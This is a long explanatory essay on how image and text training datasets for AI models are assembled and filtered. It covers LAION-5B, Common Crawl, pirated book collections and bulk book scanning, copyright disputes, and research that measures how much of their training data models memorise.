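To keep the sums short, suppose CLIP used four numbers instead of 512 and turned the heron picture into *u* = (2, 1, 0, 2) and the caption "Grey heron in a flooded field" into *v* = (4, 1, 2, −2). The top line of the formula is 8 + 1 + 0 − 4 = 5. The length of *u* is √(4 + 1 + 0 + 4) = 3, and the length of *v* is √(16 + 1 + 4 + 4) = 5. The similarity is 5 / (3 × 5), or 0.33, so the pair stays in the dataset.

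If the illustrator had instead written "My latest watercolour", and CLIP had turned this into (2, 4, 1, −2), the vector would still have length 5, but the numerator would fall to 4 and the similarity to 0.27. LAION would have dropped the pair. It would have kept a French caption with the same score, because its cut-off was lower for languages other than English.

Buschek and Thorp found that 16% of the dataset scored within 0.01 of the cut-off, so raising it by 0.01 would have removed 937,489,831 pairs. Their conclusion that the content of the pictures plays no part in which pairs are kept is too strong, since the score is computed from that content. But it's fair to say that nobody had a reason, based on what the pictures show, for putting the cut-off on one side of those pairs rather than the other. LAION chose the cut-off by training a trial model and testing it on benchmarks such as ImageNet,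 so the Mechanical Turk workers who labelled ImageNet helped to set it.

The language detector classed 34 million captions as Luxembourgish, a language with about 300,000 speakers. Most of those that Buschek and Thorp looked at were in English or another language. An English caption mislabelled this way only had to meet the easier cut-off.

### Who wrote the captions

Buschek and Thorp also found that nearly 155 million pairs, about one in forty, came from Pinterest, 140 million from Shopify, a platform for online shops, and 72 million from SlidePlayer, a site for sharing presentations. All three host many pictures, which tend to have alternative text. Pinterest uses it as the visible caption, so its users learned to write it. Shopify's merchants write it to rank higher on Google. SlidePlayer apparently uses software to fill it in with the words on the slide.

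The free labour in this step varies in kind. Somebody who describes a photograph for blind readers is doing cultural labour, but a merchant who types "Heart Shaped Sunnies" is advertising sunglasses. Critics who describe LAION-5B as a plundered archive of human culture should allow for how much of it is shop listings and slides. Even so, the dataset could not have existed without the captions all these people wrote.

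The filter is also more likely to keep images with good captions. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Agnew and colleagues, 2024) measured what filtering with CLIP does to CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion pairs that the DataComp research project drew from Common Crawl by similar methods. Pairs from stock-photo agencies and from American and British news sites passed at much higher rates than average, probably because such sites describe their pictures accurately. The filter dropped material about LGBTQ+ people and non-Western countries more often, including some groups that were already under-represented in the unfiltered data. Perversely, an illustrator who writes careful alternative text is more likely to end up in the dataset than one who leaves a default file name there.

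### The aesthetic filter

A picture can match its caption perfectly and still be ugly. LAION therefore made a second filter for people who wanted to train image generators, which Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes. It predicts how a person would answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" The predictor takes the numbers that a larger version of CLIP produces for a picture, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results:

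score = *b* + *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + …

The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from pictures that people had rated. LAION ran the predictor over the English part of LAION-5B and published subsets at several cut-offs: 1.2 billion pairs with a score of at least 4.5, 600 million at 5, 12 million at 6 and 625,000 at 6.5. The developers of the first version of Stable Diffusion used the subset with scores of at least 5.

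Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced the ratings to their sources in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*. They found one source only through an unlisted video that Schuhmann had posted in a chat group.

| Source of ratings | Pictures | Who rated them | Average ratings per picture | Consent of the pictures' makers | Consent of the raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis | 255,530 photographs | Members of dpchallenge.com, a photography contest site | 210 | No | No |
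| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 AI-generated pictures | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 | Yes | Yes |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 pictures from LAION-5B | 18 volunteers | 1.5 | No | Yes |

Members of a photography contest site took the photographs and voted on them as a hobby. Researchers copied the photographs and votes in 2012, ten years before anyone used them to choose training images for Stable Diffusion.

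Buschek and Thorp argue that a very small group of people, among them a 65-year-old engineer in Wisconsin, had an outsized influence on what image generators produce. This is right for the AI-generated pictures, where the 50 most active raters supplied 87% of the ratings. It is less convincing for the photographs. The 50 busiest reviewers on the contest site wrote about 7.5 million reviews in total, but the photographs in the table alone have more than 50 million ratings. Schuhmann's own choice of predictor is better evidence of one person's influence. He tried several kinds and released the one whose highly ranked pictures he liked best, although some of the others matched the human ratings slightly better.

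Shortly after Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022, the writer Andy Baio and the programmer Simon Willison put the 12 million pairs with scores of 6 or more into a searchable database. *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion* (Willison, 2022) lists the largest sources. Pinterest came first with just over a million pictures, followed by Fine Art America, which sells art prints, with 601,106. The stock agency 123RF was third with 497,244, and SlidePlayer was not in the top five.

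Baio also searched the captions for artists' names. The name of Thomas Kinkade, the American painter of glowing cottages, appeared with 9,268 pictures, while that of Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy illustrator whose name was popular in prompts, appeared with 15. More of Rutkowski's work may be in the rest of the training data, and captions don't always name the artist. The hosting site doesn't reliably show who made an image either, because anyone can pin somebody else's painting on Pinterest. The heron might therefore be in the database even if the illustrator had kept it off every large platform.

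### Testing the filter

Taylor and colleagues carried out the fullest audit of the aesthetic filter. They analysed the 1.2 billion pairs in the subset with scores of 4.5 and above, then ran the predictor on 249,351 public-domain images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York and 81,444 images from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly Western art, mostly from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. For most comparisons they used a cutoff of 6.5, because researchers often treat that score as the mark of high quality.

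In the whole subset, 25 web domains supply about 36% of the pictures, and most of them belong to shops, stock agencies and web hosts. Among pictures with scores of 6.5 or more, the top 25 domains supply about 52%. Nearly half of these domains are not in the top 25 for the whole subset, and the new ones are mainly sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt, Redbubble, SmugMug and 500px. Taylor and colleagues suggest that these people's work may be driving the development of image generators while some of them are losing jobs to the same technology.

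The audit can't establish how much the top-scoring subset influences image generators. Researchers do use it for fine-tuning, a short final round of training that adjusts a model's output, but it holds only 625,000 pictures, and Stable Diffusion's makers used the far larger subset of images scoring 5 or above. The figures do show that independent artists make up a larger share of the images when developers select the best-looking ones from the web. This supports the charge of extractivism by countering the suggestion that such artists' work is negligible among billions of product photographs.

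The museum results were lopsided. Only 177 of the 249,351 images scored 6.5 or more, and 55 of those were by two Japanese printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige. These are the scores for ten of the museum's 19 departments:

| Department | Images | Median score | 6 or more | 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 | 15 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 435 | 13 |
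| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 474 | 49 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 1 |
| Arts of Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 3 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |

The cut-off of 6.5 is very strict, but the results are similar at the cut-off of 5 that Stable Diffusion's makers used. The median score is below 5 in 15 of the 19 departments, so more than half the images in each of those departments would have failed.

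Taylor and colleagues see an "imperial gaze" here, a habit of judging the world's art by white Western taste. But the predictor may just give low scores to photographs of objects, as they partly concede. In their table, European sculpture and decorative art scored about as low as Greek and Roman art, and a smaller share of it than of Islamic art scored 6 or more. Comparing only flat pictures, such as Persian miniatures and European portraits, would be a better test. The evidence for a bias towards realism is much stronger, because nearly everything in WikiArt is a flat picture. The predictor gave 6.5 or more to 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, and to one of 762 by Picasso. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6.

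### Openness and its limits

Outsiders could do this counting because LAION published its data. Before that, OpenAI's 400 million pairs and Google's dataset of 6.6 billion were private, and the largest public collection had about 100 million. Schuhmann and colleagues argue that this secrecy had concentrated research in a few companies and left everyone else unable to trace a model's faults to its data. Their own dataset supports the second point. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found links to more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in it. LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version of about 5.5 billion pairs the following year. Buschek and Thorp, who are otherwise hard on LAION, credit it for publishing its data.

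LAION published only links to the images. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) points out that this spares the dataset's makers from hosting anything that might infringe copyright. Whoever downloads the images becomes responsible for respecting each site's terms, but may assume that someone has already taken care of it.

LAION argues that site owners have consented if they let Common Crawl in, because the crawler obeys robots.txt, a file in which owners can tell crawlers to keep out. But the owner of a site often didn't make the pictures on it, and an illustrator whose work appears on Pinterest can't edit Pinterest's robots.txt. Many makers also object in ways that a crawler doesn't check, such as watermarks. Lee and colleagues found watermarks on 176 (13%) of 1,308 random pictures from LAION-5B. LAION had given each picture a watermark score so that users could avoid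 marked ones, but at the usual setting, only a third of the flagged pictures had a watermark, and half of the watermarked pictures weren't flagged.

In CommonPool, which Lee and colleagues studied more closely, about 60% of the sampled pictures from the 50 largest domains came from sites whose terms forbid scraping. That figure is rough because pictures are often stored on a hosting company's server, whose terms may differ from those of the page that displayed them, and the published data leave out the page's address.

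Schuhmann and colleagues recommend the LAION dataset for academic research only and say that models trained on it should not go into production without further curation. This warning had no force, because LAION released its links and scores under a Creative Commons licence that permits commercial use. One of LAION's two sponsors was Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, and Schuhmann and colleagues' paper lists Stable Diffusion among the successes that demonstrate the data's value. An artist may reasonably feel that the pictures were collected in the name of research and then used for business.

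### Image models since LAION

Developers now disclose much less. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, released in 2024, Stability AI mentions little more than "synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". Taylor and colleagues quote this phrase as an example of the new vagueness. They think the scrutiny of LAION and the lawsuits may have contributed to it. Some of what outsiders know about Midjourney comes from a leaked list of 16,000 artists, which *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (2025) describes as used in its training. The companies behind the leading image generators have published nothing that would let artists look themselves up, as they could in Baio and Willison's database until it went offline in December 2023.

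This makes comparisons between companies unreliable. LAION's faults are known because it made its data public, and the lack of similar findings about a closed model is not evidence that its data are cleaner. Current models may no longer rely on LAION-5B, but its methods have spread. Taylor and colleagues note that other developers have used the aesthetic predictor to select pictures for private corporate datasets.

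Some groups still build image datasets openly. *MONET* (2026), a large public dataset, excludes every picture whose web address contains the name of a known stock-photo provider, such as Getty or Shutterstock. Its makers describe this as a precaution, not as legal clearance. The filter helps well-known companies, but it would not remove pictures hosted on an illustrator's own domain.

The illustrator's six-word caption might be missing from the dataset altogether. *MONET* comes with new descriptions from vision-language models, which write text about pictures, because alternative text is so often poor. These models generally learned to describe pictures from captions that people had written, so her caption could have helped to train the software that replaced it.

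## How text datasets are assembled

Developers of language models want both news reports and novels, but they get them by different routes. If a regional newspaper puts a report on its website, any crawler can reach it. To get a novel that is sold as a paperback and an ebook, a developer has to license it, buy it or find a pirated copy.

### What Common Crawl collects

The report most likely reaches a model through Common Crawl. Gil Elbaz founded the nonprofit in 2007 after leaving Google, which he feared was becoming a "monopoly of innovation" because it held so much data. He wanted small companies and researchers to have the kind of web archive that only large search companies could afford. Common Crawl had only one employee around 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3. More than 80% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in GPT-3's data came from the archive, according to *A Critical Analysis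 of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024), which draws on interviews with the nonprofit's director and its main engineer.

The crawler can't visit every page, so since 2017 Common Crawl has ranked web domains by a measure called harmonic centrality:

score of a domain = 1/*d*₁ + 1/*d*₂ + 1/*d*₃ + …

There is one term for every other domain that leads to this one, and *d* is the smallest number of links needed to get from that domain to this one. If 200 domains link to the newspaper directly and another 3,000 link to one of those 200, the newspaper scores 200 + 3,000/2 = 1,700, ignoring longer routes. If five domains link to the novelist's own site and 40 more link to those five, her site scores 25. The crawler is more likely to visit the newspaper, and takes more of its pages when it does. Common Crawl also gives priority to addresses that are new or that it hasn't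 visited for a while.

In October 2026, Common Crawl's crawler saved 2.16 billion pages in two weeks, according to its *October 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). The pages came from 34.3 million registered domains, an average of about 63 pages each. Of the addresses, 38% were new to the archive.

Common Crawl contains only a sample of pages from each site, so it doesn't include all of Wikipedia. It is often described as a copy of the internet, which its engineer told Baack is "absolutely not true". It saves the text and code of web pages but rarely images or PDFs, so a novel will be missing unless somebody has posted its text as a web page. Most of the text is in English. Facebook has long blocked the crawler, and many news sites now do too.

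### From web page to training text

Developers clean the raw archive before training on it, because it is full of menus, error messages, spam and pornography. OpenAI and Meta no longer say how they clean their data, so the best recent account comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its models together with the training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the institute processed 104 crawls, the last from December 2024.

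The developers began with 252.6 billion documents. Their software extracted the text of each page, then dropped pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages with too many symbols or too much repetition, and pages that weren't in English. That left 38.8 billion documents. Removing exact copies, many of them repeated crawls of the same page, cut the number to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies cut it to 9.8 billion. Finally, the software deleted long passages that recurred across pages, such as headers and footers. These passages made up 14% of the remaining text, and deleting them left about 9.7 billion documents.

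The flood report would probably end up in the dataset, though perhaps not under the newspaper's name. When several sites carry almost the same text, the software keeps the version with the latest crawl date. If an agency story runs in forty newspapers, the copy it keeps may come from a site that only reprinted the story.

A classifier, a small program that sorts text, then scored each document's quality by how closely it resembled a set of good examples. These were mostly conversations with chatbots, along with answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The developers used ordinary web text as counter-examples. A news report therefore scores well if it reads like a chatbot's answer, which is an odd standard for journalism.

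Older filters used other criteria. The research group EleutherAI kept pages that resembled those Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Google's C4 dataset excluded any page containing a word from a list of "dirty" words, which removed harmless pages by and for LGBTQ+ people. Baack criticises both methods and the habit of reusing a few filtered versions of Common Crawl. That habit has persisted. *Apertus* (2025), which documents an openly developed multilingual model, shows that all the model's English web datasets are overlapping subsets of Common Crawl. *OPEN-1B*, from September 2026, combines two such datasets without removing the overlap, so the flood report may appear twice in its model's training data.

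Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) note in *Organize the Web* that developers publish these huge collections with no summary of what they contain. They therefore sorted a sample of 200 billion tokens by topic and format, and tested what two popular filters select. One of them, FineWeb-Edu, copies a language model's ratings of how educational a page is. Small models trained on its selection averaged 54.2% on nine tests, against 51.6% for models trained without the filter. Up to 84% of the gain from this kind of filtering came from the change in the mixture of topics and formats. "Quality" here largely means usefulness for a particular test. The mixture FineWeb-Edu selects was close to the one that worked best for MMLU, an exam-style test. That mixture favoured science, history and health, and academic writing over most other formats. The best mixture for a test of common sense had more tutorials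 and more pages about hobbies and fashion.

Filtered web datasets still contain news and fiction. *FlexOlmo* (2025) separated news articles and creative writing from DCLM-Baseline, a widely used web dataset, for an experiment with closed data, and found enough of each to train on.

### Why some text gets extra weight

Developers can make a source more influential by using it more often during training. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, reports that The New York Times, in its lawsuit against OpenAI, put Common Crawl at 60% of GPT-3's training mix. Baack's figure of more than 80% is also right, because it is Common Crawl's share of the data OpenAI had collected. During training, OpenAI repeated Wikipedia and some other small collections but used less than half of the Common Crawl text.

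Olmo 3's developers chose their proportions by training many tiny models on different mixtures, measuring how each did on a range of tests, and calculating which mixture should work best. The last column below is the second column divided by the first, which is the average number of times the model was trained on each token.

| Source | Tokens collected (billions) | Tokens in the training mix (billions) | Average uses per token |
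|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 8,140 | 4,510 | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 | 805 | 0.83 |
| Code from GitHub | 137 | 409 | 3.0 |
| Web pages about mathematics | 34.1 | 152 | 4.5 |
| Scientific papers with their formulas | 21.4 | 50.8 | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 | 2.51 | 0.68 |

Code and mathematics gained the most. Wikipedia, which developers used to favour, makes up only 0.04% of the mix, although its influence may be greater because other websites copy and paraphrase it. The mix has no separate collection of novels.

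Commercial developers have been eager to train on books. In a message disclosed in a lawsuit by authors, a senior manager at Meta wrote that "books are actually more important than web data". The Washington Post's *Inside an AI start-up's plan*, citing other court filings, reports that an Anthropic co-founder suggested in January 2023 that books could teach a model "how to write well" instead of copying "low quality internet speak". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), issued in a case that three authors brought against Anthropic, found that the company came to value books like theirs most highly because of how they were written, and wanted prose that "an editor would approve of". The judge added that Anthropic could have managed without books, but would have had to spend more on staff writers, engineers and electricity.

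At that stage of the case the judge had to resolve doubtful points in the authors' favour, so his account may overstate how much the books mattered. But he did identify what Anthropic saved. A published novel contains the work of the novelist, the editor who cut a chapter and the copy-editor who checked the dates, and the company would have had to pay its own staff for something similar.

### Novels from shadow libraries

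For some years the cheapest source of hundreds of thousands of edited books was a shadow library, a website that distributes books without permission. In 2020 an independent developer, Shawn Presser, downloaded all of one, Bibliotik, converted the ebooks to plain text and released them as Books3. EleutherAI included Books3 in the Pile, a public training dataset, and Meta used Books3 to train the first LLaMA model.

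Outsiders knew little about which books the dataset contained until Alex Reisner, a programmer who writes for The Atlantic, identified most of them. Reisner (2023), in *Revealed*, explains that each book in the Pile was a single enormous line labelled "text", with no title or author. He wrote one program to find the ISBNs, the numbers that publishers print in their books, and another to look them up in an online catalogue. He found about 190,000 entries and identified more than 170,000, a third of them fiction. Over 30,000 came from Penguin Random House and its imprints, 33 were by Margaret Atwood, and 102 were pulp novels by L. Ron Hubbard. He later made 183,000 of the entries searchable, so that authors could look for their own books.

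Library Genesis, or LibGen, is much larger than Books3. Russian scientists created it around 2008 for readers who couldn't get or afford academic work. The Atlantic's *The Unbelievable Scale of AI's Pirated-Books Problem* (2025) reports that it held more than 7.5 million books and 81 million research papers. Reisner took these numbers from a January 2025 copy of its catalogue, which let him list the works without downloading any. The numbers cover everything LibGen offered, but nobody outside the companies knows which parts Meta or OpenAI trained on, and some titles were added after Meta had taken its copy. OpenAI told Reisner that it last used these datasets in 2021.

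The court documents he quotes show that Meta's staff talked to companies about licensing books but complained about the price and the slow delivery. One director of engineering worried that licensing even a single book would undermine the argument that training is fair use. The team then got permission from "MZ", apparently Mark Zuckerberg, to use LibGen. Employees discussed deleting lines that contained an ISBN or the word "copyright", and not mentioning LibGen in public.

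Anthropic also collected pirated books. According to the District Court, one of its founders downloaded Books3 in early 2021 and at least five million books from LibGen that June. The company added two million from another pirate collection in 2022. These figures include duplicates. For example, the files contained five copies of *The Herd*, a novel by Andrea Bartz, one of the authors who sued.

Reisner has found film dialogue and music in training data too. Reisner's *There's No Longer Any Doubt That Hollywood Writing Is Powering AI* (2024) reports that Apple, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia had used a dataset of subtitles from more than 53,000 films and 85,000 television episodes. The dataset includes every episode of *The Wire* and, according to Nieman Lab's *Thousands of documentaries are fueling AI models* (2025), documentaries by Ken Burns and Ava DuVernay. In June 2026 Reisner reported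 that developers of music generators had pirated millions of songs.

### Buying books and cutting them up

Lawyers at AI companies knew that pirated books were a risk. In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". In an internal document, the company called the effort Project Panama and wrote, "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." Turvey emailed a couple of major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. His team then approached distributors and second-hand dealers.

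The Washington Post reports that Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars in about a year and bought millions of books, often in batches of tens of thousands, from dealers such as Better World Books. Contractors cut off the spines, fed the pages through fast scanners and sent the paper for recycling. Software then removed headers and page numbers and turned the words into numbers for training. Authors earn a small royalty when a developer buys a new copy but nothing when it buys a second-hand one, and most of what Anthropic bought seems to have been second-hand.

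The judge held that scanning bought books and training on them was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Buying books in bulk has since spread. In 2026, for 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*, a bookseller hid a tracking device in an order of about 1,000 books. The order ended up at an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas, where employees said they did nothing but cut up and scan books for AI training.

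Other suspicious orders are harder to interpret. *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was 'spam'* (Sataua, 2026) describes a request from a company called 2077AI for 3,001 mostly academic titles, to be shipped to China. The company never mentioned AI training and didn't answer questions. ISBNdb, a book-data company, had advertised bulk orders of up to a million books for AI developers, but says it never launched the service.

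Scanning a paperback in this way destroys the copy, whereas downloading a file leaves the original intact. This hardly matters for an ordinary novel, since thousands of other copies exist, but it is a serious loss for a rare book. Anthropic says it neither buys nor destroys rare or antiquarian books.

### The dispute over paywalled articles

In November 2025 Reisner reported in The Atlantic that Common Crawl had copied millions of articles from behind paywalls and had lied to publishers who asked it to remove them. Many news sites send the whole article to the reader's browser, along with a script that hides the text from anyone who hasn't subscribed. A crawler that doesn't run the script saves the full article. Reisner also found articles from The New York Times and Danish publishers in the archive after Common Crawl had agreed to remove them, though its public search tool didn't show them.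 OpenAI and Anthropic each gave the nonprofit $250,000 in 2023, according to PPC Land.

Common Crawl denied the accusations the same day. In *Setting the Record Straight*, its executive director, Skrenta (2025), writes that the crawler identifies itself by name, obeys site owners' robots.txt files and visits only publicly accessible pages. It never logs in or uses methods designed to get round restrictions. He says Common Crawl cannot edit its archive files after publication without damaging their integrity, so it handles removals by leaving the pages out of later crawls and hiding them from its search tools. He calls this standard practice in web archiving and says nobody ever claimed that removal was instant or complete. He adds that donations from AI companies are a small part of the budget and give them no influence, and that tens of thousands of academic papers, many unrelated to AI,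 have relied on the archive.

Both men can be right about paywalls. A crawler that never logs in can still collect an article the publisher meant to sell. Skrenta can fairly reply that a publisher who sends the full text to every visitor has not restricted access to it, but that doesn't mean the publisher agreed to its use. His explanation of removals confirms the main fact, that old articles stay in the files and anyone who downloads the files gets them. Libraries have good reasons to keep archives unchanged, but Common Crawl could issue new files without the articles, at a cost. Whether it lied depends on what it told each publisher at the time.

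Publishers have since become more insistent. In April 2026 the News/Media Alliance, an American trade body, issued a statement on behalf of 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today. In *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, it asked the nonprofit to delete articles on request and forbid the use of its archive for AI. In June Digital Content Next, another trade body, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter. It argued that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime" and said its lawyers were examining whether Common Crawl had misled publishers about removals, which could be grounds for a claim.

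So far the publishers have gained little beyond a better way to refuse future crawls. Common Crawl now publishes a registry of sites that have opted out, including more than 900 under the News/Media Alliance's entry. Skrenta declined to comment on the June letter, though he told a Common Crawl forum that the nonprofit was helping to develop standards for site owners to state their preferences. Even full deletion from Common Crawl would come too late for the flood report, because developers have already copied the old crawls into datasets such as FineWeb and DCLM, and those copies would remain.

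### The charge of data laundering

Critics call the path from a nonprofit's archive to a company's product "data laundering", a phrase popularised in 2022 by Andy Baio, who had helped to make LAION's pictures searchable. They argue that a nonprofit or a university group can copy material more easily than a company could, because research has more public goodwill and a better claim to fair use. The group then gives the collection away, and a company trains a commercial model on it. If a novelist complains, the group says it only supplied data, and the company says the data were already public. The News/Media Alliance makes the same point when it calls Common Crawl a "backdoor".

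Common Crawl's policy gives the critics some support. Its director told Baack that the archive should collect whatever is on the web, including hate speech, and that its users should decide what to leave out. This is useful to linguists who study slurs, but it also leaves decisions about permission to developers, many of whom reuse a version someone else filtered and never make those decisions themselves.

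The word "laundering" doesn't fit Common Crawl well, because a money launderer hides where the money came from and Common Crawl records the address of every page it saves. Elbaz founded it 13 years before GPT-3, so he can hardly have meant it as a front for AI companies. The word fits Meta's behaviour much better, since its employees discussed removing copyright notices from pirated books. Books3 is somewhere in between, because it had lost its titles and some of its copyright notices, but Presser told Reisner that the notices disappeared by accident when he converted the files.

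Presser defends Books3 by arguing that without it only OpenAI could do what OpenAI was doing. The same defence is stronger for Common Crawl, which didn't take its pages from a pirate site. Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have their own crawlers, but the researchers who built the multilingual model BLOOM could not have collected terabytes of text themselves. *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents a small model whose entire training run outsiders can audit. About 80% of the model's 450 billion training tokens are web data derived from Common Crawl. Auditors need open data too. Reisner could list the books in Books3 only because somebody had published the dataset. The archive also serves people who don't work on AI. On Techdirt, Tori Noble argues that journalists and watchdogs depend on automated access to the web to find security flaws and investigate discrimination.

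These arguments support having open archives, but they give the novelist no reason to accept that a company may sell what it made from her book. A company can use an open archive without publishing anything in return. Open datasets built on unlicensed work can also be forced offline. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) notes that rights holders have used copyright law to remove copies of the Pile, which takes the data away from auditors as well. The paper instead offers eight terabytes of text that is out of copyright or that the owners have licensed for anyone to use, which would exclude the novel.

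In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) worry about what will happen if every publisher blocks access to its work. They report that the most valuable material is the most likely to disappear from the open web, while large companies secure data through exclusive deals. Baack suggests that Common Crawl could keep its archive open but require anyone who trains on it to credit the source, or even to disclose how they filtered it. The publishers' proposed ban on AI use would be simpler, but it would most affect groups that publish their data, like the Allen Institute, while a company with its own crawler could keep collecting data as before.

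## What a trained model keeps of the works

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in a lawsuit by authors, states that its language models do not store "any particular excerpt of training data" during training. It compares a model to a student who takes practice exams and learns from her mistakes. Authors who sue AI companies tend to describe the same models as giant copying machines. If they are right, selling access to a model means selling their books in another form. If OpenAI is right, the company is selling something learned from the books, and the charge of extraction has to rest on consent, money or ownership instead. Experiments published since 2023 don't fully support either side.

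### Why training produces both patterns and copies

Training reduces the error on each token or picture, averaged over the whole dataset. For a language model, the average is

average error = −(1/*N*) · Σ log *p*(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁)

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gives to each token *w*ₜ. For an image generator such as Stable Diffusion, it is

average error = (1/*N*) · Σ |*ε* − *f*(*x*′, *c*, *a*)|²

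where *f* is the model's estimate of the speckle *ε*, given the noisy picture *x*′, its caption *c* and the noise level *a*, and *N* is the number of training examples.

Neither formula has a term for originality, so training can lower the error either by learning general patterns or by storing exact text. General patterns usually lower it most, because weights that capture how English sentences tend to continue reduce the error slightly on billions of tokens, while storing one exact paragraph from a novel reduces it a lot but only on that paragraph. But a paragraph that appears on a thousand websites is counted a thousand times in the sum, so storing it exactly may reduce the error enough to justify the capacity it takes up.

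OpenAI monitors its training by measuring the model's error on text held back from training. A model that had only memorised its training text would do badly on this test, so good results are strong evidence that the model has learned general patterns. They don't rule out that it has also memorised some passages.

### How researchers measure memorisation

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, count a passage as memorised if somebody could reconstruct it by examining the model in any way. Extraction is narrower, because the model must produce the passage as output. If a model outputs a long and distinctive passage that wasn't in the prompt, its weights must encode that passage. A failed attempt to extract a passage is weaker evidence that the model hasn't memorised it, because another method might succeed.

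Output can also mislead in the other direction. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, point out that a model may give the right answer to a sum because it can add. They therefore measure memorisation in bits, by asking how much the model helps to compress a text beyond what a general knowledge of the language would allow:

memorisation of *x* = *H*(*x* | reference model) − *H*(*x* | reference model and trained model)

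*H* is the length of the shortest encoding. If a paragraph takes 300 bits to encode with a good reference model and only 40 when the trained model is also available, the trained model has memorised 260 bits of it.

For books, Cooper and colleagues use a test that is easier to picture. They take 100 tokens from a book, give the model the first 50, and calculate the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

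*p* = *p*₁ · *p*₂ · … · *p*₅₀

Because *p* is the product of 50 probabilities, it is tiny unless nearly all of them are high. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 50%, *p* is about one in a quadrillion. At 90% each, it is about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if *p* is at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. They then move ten characters further into the book and repeat the test, about 27,000 times for *The Great Gatsby*.

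To check that they weren't counting good guesses as memory, they also tested Meta's Llama models on four books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came near the threshold. Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, yielded only famous quotations that appear in a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, such as lines from the King James Bible.

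### How much fits in the weights

Morris and colleagues estimated how much a model can store by training small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn. These models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. Earlier work with made-up facts had found about 2 bits per weight, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026).

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. If their estimate of 3.6 bits per weight holds at that size, the model can store 28.8 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per training token. If storing a token exactly takes 3 bits once the model has learned the language, the whole training text would need 45 trillion bits, roughly 1,600 times the available space.

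A novel of 100,000 tokens would need only 300,000 bits, though. The same model could hold 96,000 such novels if it held nothing else, and a single novel would take up about one part in 840,000 of a model with 70 billion weights. The compression argument, that a model is too small to contain its training data, is therefore right about the dataset as a whole but doesn't rule out that the model contains a particular book. Whether a model stores a book depends on whether doing so lowers its error enough to justify the space, which is much more likely if the text is repeated in the training data. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorise individual examples until they are full, then increasingly learn general patterns instead.

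The limit is tighter for pictures. The first version of Stable Diffusion had 890 million weights and, by one count, 160 million training pictures. Even if every weight could store 32 bits of picture data, the model would have only 22 bytes per picture. The heron painting is 786,432 numbers, so the model can't have stored more than a trace of it, unless it stored much less of nearly everything else.

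### Pictures that came back out

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, showed that Stable Diffusion had kept some of its training pictures. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training pictures and generated 500 images from each, 175 million in all. When many of the 500 were nearly identical, they suspected that the model had stored a picture and compared the images with the original.

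The researchers found 94 near-copies using a strict rule about the distance between pixels, and 13 more by eye. (They give the total as 109, although these figures add up to 107.) Most of these pictures appeared at least 100 times in the training data. Photographs of recognisable people made up 58%, products for sale 17%, and logos and posters 14%, so few could have been paintings. When the researchers tried the 10,000 most unusual pictures instead, they extracted none.

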